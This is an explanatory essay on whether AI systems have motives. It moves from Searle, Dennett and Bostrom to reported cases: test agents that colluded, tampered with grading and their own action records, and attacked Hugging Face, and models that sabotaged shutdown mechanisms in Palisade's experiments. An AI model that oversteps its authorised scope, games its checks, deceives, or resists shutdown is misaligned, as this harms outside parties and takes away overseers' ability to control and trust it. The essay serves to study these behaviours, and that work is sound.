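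The models' judgments also depended on whether Robin was asserting anything. In one version, a teacher asked her to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment, and she said she didn't believe it. When the models reasoned before answering, this change raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

Zheng and colleagues then compared what the models would say in Robin's position with what they inferred about her from her words. If her evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false, the models in her place would only deny it. Yet when Robin said the paradoxical sentence, the models inferred that she might be in that position. In their written reasoning, they often cited the paradox and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of these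 texts. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

This is good evidence that a model can talk correctly about belief without working out what the speaker believes. The mismatch between the models' two roles is stronger evidence than their written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. But none of this shows that the models have no beliefs, since a philosophy student, who does have beliefs, might also recognise the paradox from a textbook.

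### The Chinese Room and language models

Searle's argument applies to a language model as it did to the program that answered questions about a hamburger. The chatbot's reply about the rook has derived intentionality, because people gave the words their meaning, and its apparent wish to please the player is only as-if intentionality. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream*, published after Searle's death in 2025, still uses the Chinese Room to separate human thought from what AI systems do.

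If Searle's Connection Principle is right, a model can literally want something only if it could be conscious of wanting it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that in a 2020 survey, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that they would exist by 2100. Under Searle's principle, most of these researchers would have reason to doubt that current models want anything, but not to expect that models never will.

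Some critics think the internal states that models develop in training weaken the comparison with Searle's room. The Othello network developed states that correspond to tiles and affect its moves, though nobody wrote rules telling it to keep track of the board. Searle's man could do all the network's calculations without learning that there is a board, but, as with the original room, his ignorance doesn't settle what is true of the whole system. The experiment also partly meets Searle's demand for a theory that excludes the stomach. As far as anyone knows, no state of the stomach stands for a tile on a board, so researchers couldn't alter one to make the stomach act as if the tile had changed colour.

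Other critics say that the symbols a model handles already mean something. Jumbly Grindrod argues that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. Even if he is right, this may show only that the words have meaning, which Searle would accept, and not that the model has mental states. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning lies in how concepts are connected. For example, calling something a dog supports the inference that it is an animal. On this view, a model's own states would have meaning, which contradicts Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics.

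Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment is easier to test than Searle's argument. An octopus listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. Bender and Koller argued that it would fail when a good reply depended on circumstances it couldn't observe, so better models can count against their argument. Better chatbots can't refute Searle, because he didn't predict that programs would fail. His critics have to show that his premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics is false, or that it doesn't apply to a working machine.

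### Dennett on counterfeit people

In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023, Dennett called for a ban on AI systems that pass for human beings. He compared them to counterfeit money and wanted severe penalties for both making them and passing them on. He warned that they could destroy people's trust in one another, and with it their freedom. He wrote that we naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist.

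This is consistent with his earlier work. Anyone who takes the intentional stance has to work out what the system ought to want, given its purpose, and a counterfeit person's purpose is hidden. A lonely man may conclude from a chatbot's affectionate messages that it cares about him, although the company designed it to keep him paying. He would predict its behaviour better if he ascribed to it the aim of keeping him talking.

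Dennett could object to AI systems that pass as human without agreeing with Searle that they have no beliefs. A forged banknote can buy as much as a real one until somebody notices, and it does harm because people mistake it for real money. Similarly, a system that had beliefs could still deceive people about whether it was human.

The chess player runs a smaller risk of the same kind, even if she knows she is talking to a machine. If she treats the second reply as a candid friend's opinion, she will capture the knight and lose her rook. She is still taking the intentional stance if she assumes the chatbot tends to agree with whatever she suggests, but she will then check the move before playing it.

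## Motives in accounts of dangerous AI behaviour

In October 2014, Searle reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that a computer has no motives, so it can't set out to destroy anyone. If he was right, people who fear that an AI system will turn on them are wrongly attributing motives to a machine, like a driver who gets angry at a car.

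### Searle's argument against Bostrom

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A malicious machine is a danger to us only if its malice is real.
2. Real malice, like any other motive, requires consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So there is no real danger that computers will rise up and kill us on their own.

In a passage that Ned O'Gorman quotes in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle wrote that it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. But he thought it unrealistic that computers might do this because of their own beliefs and desires.

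Premise 3 is about computers as we now build them. Searle compared a computer model of a heart, which pumps nothing, with an artificial heart, which pumps blood. He still allowed that an artificial brain could be conscious, so the premise, even if true, offers no reassurance about such a machine. His support for it in the review also seems thin. A commenter called rgb, in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), complained that Searle compares a person with a spell-checking program. The difference between those two doesn't rule out psychological states in every computer, though Searle also had his Chinese Room argument.

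Premise 2 follows from Searle's view that a state is intrinsically about something only if it could become conscious. In the review, he applied this view to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle wrote that Kasparov has to be conscious of such things as a knight threatening his queen in order to play and win. He argued that Deep Blue does not literally play chess because it is conscious of nothing, but this argument is compatible with Deep Blue having won the match.

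The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the same point with a more alarming game. In it, you are trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, not whether it meets somebody's definition of a chess player.

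Premise 1 is ambiguous. On one reading, it means only that a machine without real malice isn't really malicious, which is trivially true. But to conclude that there is no danger, Searle needs the further claim that only a malicious machine would do us such harm, and he gives little reason to believe it. He asks why the right behaviour isn't enough, and answers that it is enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess, but that a malicious motive has to be a real one.

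In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argued against Searle that the danger of AI lies in what it does and that its consciousness is irrelevant. His example was Google's effort to make its self-driving cars safe, which was necessary whether or not the cars were conscious. He expected much greater danger from computers that ran the world economy or served as everyone's companions.

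Searle's argument would be stronger if a system had to be conscious to plan well enough to threaten people. MIRI concedes that we can't rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for human thinking. But Searle would have trouble relying on this possibility if he did make the admission about silicon chips that Dennett reported, since it implies that a body run by such a chip could do anything a murderer can do.

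### Dangerous goals without malice

Bostrom had anticipated the objection in a footnote to his book, where he wrote that a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", contrary to Searle's view, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. Chalmers took a similar precaution in a paper on the same subject by stipulating that he would measure intelligence wholly by behaviour.

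According to MIRI, Bostrom's argument requires only a system that is good at predicting the world and at choosing actions that serve some goal. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who described two ways such a system could do harm. Its designers might give it an objective that leaves out something they care about. Whatever its objective, a capable system would also tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because these help it achieve that objective.

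The first problem arises when a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them. Russell pointed out that the system will often push the others to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly. Imagine a program that manages a greenhouse and counts only the weight of the tomatoes. If each extra litre of water adds a gram of fruit, the program will take all the water it can get, including a nearby village's supply, because its objective doesn't include the village's needs.

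Computer programs have already caused harm on a small scale without any ill will. In 2012, faulty code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, lost the company $440 million in 45 minutes. The programs were efficiently doing something their programmers had not intended.

Bostrom's argument attributes goals to the system, but not malice. MIRI says that talk of a system's goals and beliefs is only shorthand, which anyone who dislikes it can replace with a paraphrase. That is true of a greenhouse program whose objective somebody can read. It is less clear for a system that nobody has built yet, because the only way to predict that it would protect itself is to ask what a rational agent with its goal would do. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the intentional stance as a method of prediction, and it could fail if real systems are too erratic for the method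 to work. But it doesn't require the system to literally have goals or beliefs, which is the only claim Searle's argument is meant to refute.

### Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language models that act by using tools. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

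Early reports disagreed about why OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented the attack as a search for information the agents needed to complete their test. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said the agents were trying to cover up their cheating. OpenAI had meanwhile given access to three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

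The strongest reason for this conclusion is that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in the flag.

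A wish to pass, combined with a false belief about the scorer, therefore explains far more of what the agents did next than a wish for the answers does. Dennett's method also allows this kind of false belief, because it grew out of true ones. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, said the agents had "confabulated" the check. Another replied that ExploitGym's published code does penalise answers obtained in unintended ways, so it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to do the same. The first reader agreed.

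Most of the direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, so the investigators had to rely on an AI model to read them. They asked it to list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and it could list several for each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
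|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to establish METR's conclusion by themselves. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% of agents and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. METR warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. The Redwood investigator's short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,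 2026), therefore says only that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents' reasons, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the model's account did not make the deception clear. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that this account might have made the changes sound too worrying, since other agents had approved them. Such a model could easily present confused, half-formed reasons as a sensible plan. Even a careful reader could be misled, because the agents' written reasoning might misstate why they acted.

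The agents' behaviour is better evidence because it doesn't depend on their explanations. Before the attack, most of their joint work went into replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of their own actions, and interfering with the grading. None of these would much help an agent that lacked only the right flag. One of the main organisers, which called itself PHASEONE[big], hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

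### What the finding rules out

If METR is right, the attack was not mainly about stealing answers, though early reports might have given that impression. Fortune's account is closer to METR's but leaves unclear whom the agents wanted to deceive. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding anything from people. METR cautions that its search could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were few.

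The agents also can't have thought that the attack was part of the task. They often wrote that it wasn't, as in "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and METR found no agent that decided it was. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). These objections rarely stopped an agent for long. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

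Each agent's wish to pass its own test also doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Some agreed to ruin their own chances to gather information for the rest. One of these still had a large budget left, but it had already seen the flag in a way it thought would disqualify it, and it concluded "Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries they couldn't use themselves. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behaviour better than any sympathy among them.

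Fortune reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board belonged to the hardest 22%, and takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve them. But the difficulty of the tasks may explain the figure. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. An agent with a task it could solve had no reason to look for help, so the agents on the board would mostly have had hard tasks even if all the agents were equally motivated.

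### What a description without motives would lose

Someone who distrusts talk of motives could describe the incident as a series of more than 70,000 messages and files, and the commands each agent ran. That description would be accurate, and might be all an engineer repairing Hugging Face's systems needed. But it would not show why agents that could already produce the right flag kept working for days, or what the three projects had in common.

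It would also give less guidance on how to prevent another attack. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI should guard the answers better. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, better-guarded answers would have made little difference, whereas telling them how the scorer worked might have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face. (They might then have quietly handed in the flags they had, which would have spoiled the test but harmed nobody else.)

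An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving new agents the same tasks with different information about the scorer and seeing which explanation better predicted their behaviour. Moving the charger distinguished the robot's goal from a rule about going north in the same way. METR could not run this experiment because it had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Its finding about motive is therefore a well-supported interpretation of one episode, but it has not been tested by experiment.

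Fortune also explains the attack from the design stance, as "reward hacking", in which a model learns during training to earn its reward by a method its trainers never intended. This might explain how the agents came to look for cheats, although METR's investigation didn't cover their training. It doesn't explain why they took an interest in Hugging Face, since an explanation of that still has to mention what they were trying to find out.

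### The comparison with ape-language research

Other researchers think AI safety work ascribes motives too freely. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

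In studies of ape language, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that apes could form sentences. When he later studied video recordings of Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

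Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming. They thought researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to models, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming would be. A striking transcript is weak evidence of scheming if the experimenters' instructions pushed the model towards the behaviour, or if nobody ran a comparison in which the model had no reason to scheme. They recommended making the experiments more rigorous rather than abandoning the research.

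Researchers who study scheming can reply that they don't need to prove the same kind of thing as ape-language researchers. Grammar is a general ability, so one pair of signs can't show that a chimpanzee has it. But one case in which an AI system disables a safeguard does show that systems of that kind can do so, whatever the cause. This is a good reason to report anecdotes about dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't justify describing them in terms of motives, which was the main target of the objection.

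Another reply is to look for evidence outside staged demonstrations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave little weight to artificial examples of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendencies. It still found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. These findings support ascribing fairly local motives to agents, such as finishing a task, but give much less support to the grander motives that the word "scheming" suggests.

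Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face to see whether agents would scheme, so the criticism of staged scenarios does not apply to it, but other criticisms do. METR's report relies on a small number of quotations that a model selected from a very large record. Its table of reasons also has no comparison group, such as agents that had found the message board but had tasks they could solve.

### Models that resist being shut down

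A dispute about shutdown shows how much a comparison group can help. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had language models work through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems.

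One explanation is that these models were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and treated the first as more important. Both explanations predict the sabotage, so we can't tell from the original result which is right.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to determine whether the sabotage came from an attempt at self-preservation or an attempt to finish the task. They repeated the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and instructed it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. A model trying to preserve itself would still have had a reason to interfere. The sabotage disappeared, which suggests that the model had only been trying to finish its work.

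This is good evidence about one model in one situation, although a clear instruction might also override a weak tendency towards self-preservation. But in Palisade's later tests, on a wider range of models, some still interfered when explicitly told not to, as often as 97% of the time in certain versions of the experiment. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the researchers worded the instruction, and on how far the prompt raised the idea of self-preservation.

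This last result looks like evidence of a wish to survive, but if a chatbot plays whatever character its conversation suggests, a prompt that emphasizes survival may lead it to play a fictional character that fights for its life. A better test might let the model finish all its problems before the shutdown. A model that cares only about the task would then have no reason to interfere, but one protecting itself still would.

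Either kind of model is a problem for the person who wants to switch it off, as Hibbard would say, but the two need different remedies. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that puts its task first, but they would be a poor safeguard against one that consistently acted to keep itself running.

### Blame and responsibility

Searle's argument is stronger as a claim about blame. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reads him as saying that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. On this view, a person is responsible for the harm a program does. Nobody would blame Knight Capital's trading programs, and a driver whose car breaks down may reasonably complain to the garage that serviced it.

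However, "misuse" is too narrow a term because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. If people there were at fault, it was for carelessness, as when a dog's owner leaves the gate open. OpenAI treats the incident roughly this way in its technical report, where it says it investigated why its existing safeguards had failed. One could also ask why so many agents had impossible tasks, although METR notes that ExploitGym's developers did not intend this. Similarly, if an instruction in the shutdown experiment was misread, whoever wrote it is partly responsible.

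Someone can deny that the AI agents were to blame without sharing Searle's view of the mind, even if they agree with Dennett that the agents had beliefs and desires. Almost everyone would say that a bear has motives, but people don't hold it morally responsible for raiding a tent.

What the agents wrote is the hardest evidence for that position to explain. One noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A human employee who wrote this would be admitting that he knew he was doing wrong. Searle would say that nobody had the thought, and that the words have only the meaning their readers give them. An interpretivist who ascribes the belief to the agent needs some other reason not to blame it, perhaps that it can't take a reproach to heart or answer for what it did.

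One LessWrong reader asked METR to name the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Another defended the idea, arguing that future models might behave better if they learned from such examples. That might be a good reason to praise the agent even if it did nothing to deserve it, just as a trainer has good reason to praise a dog for sitting.
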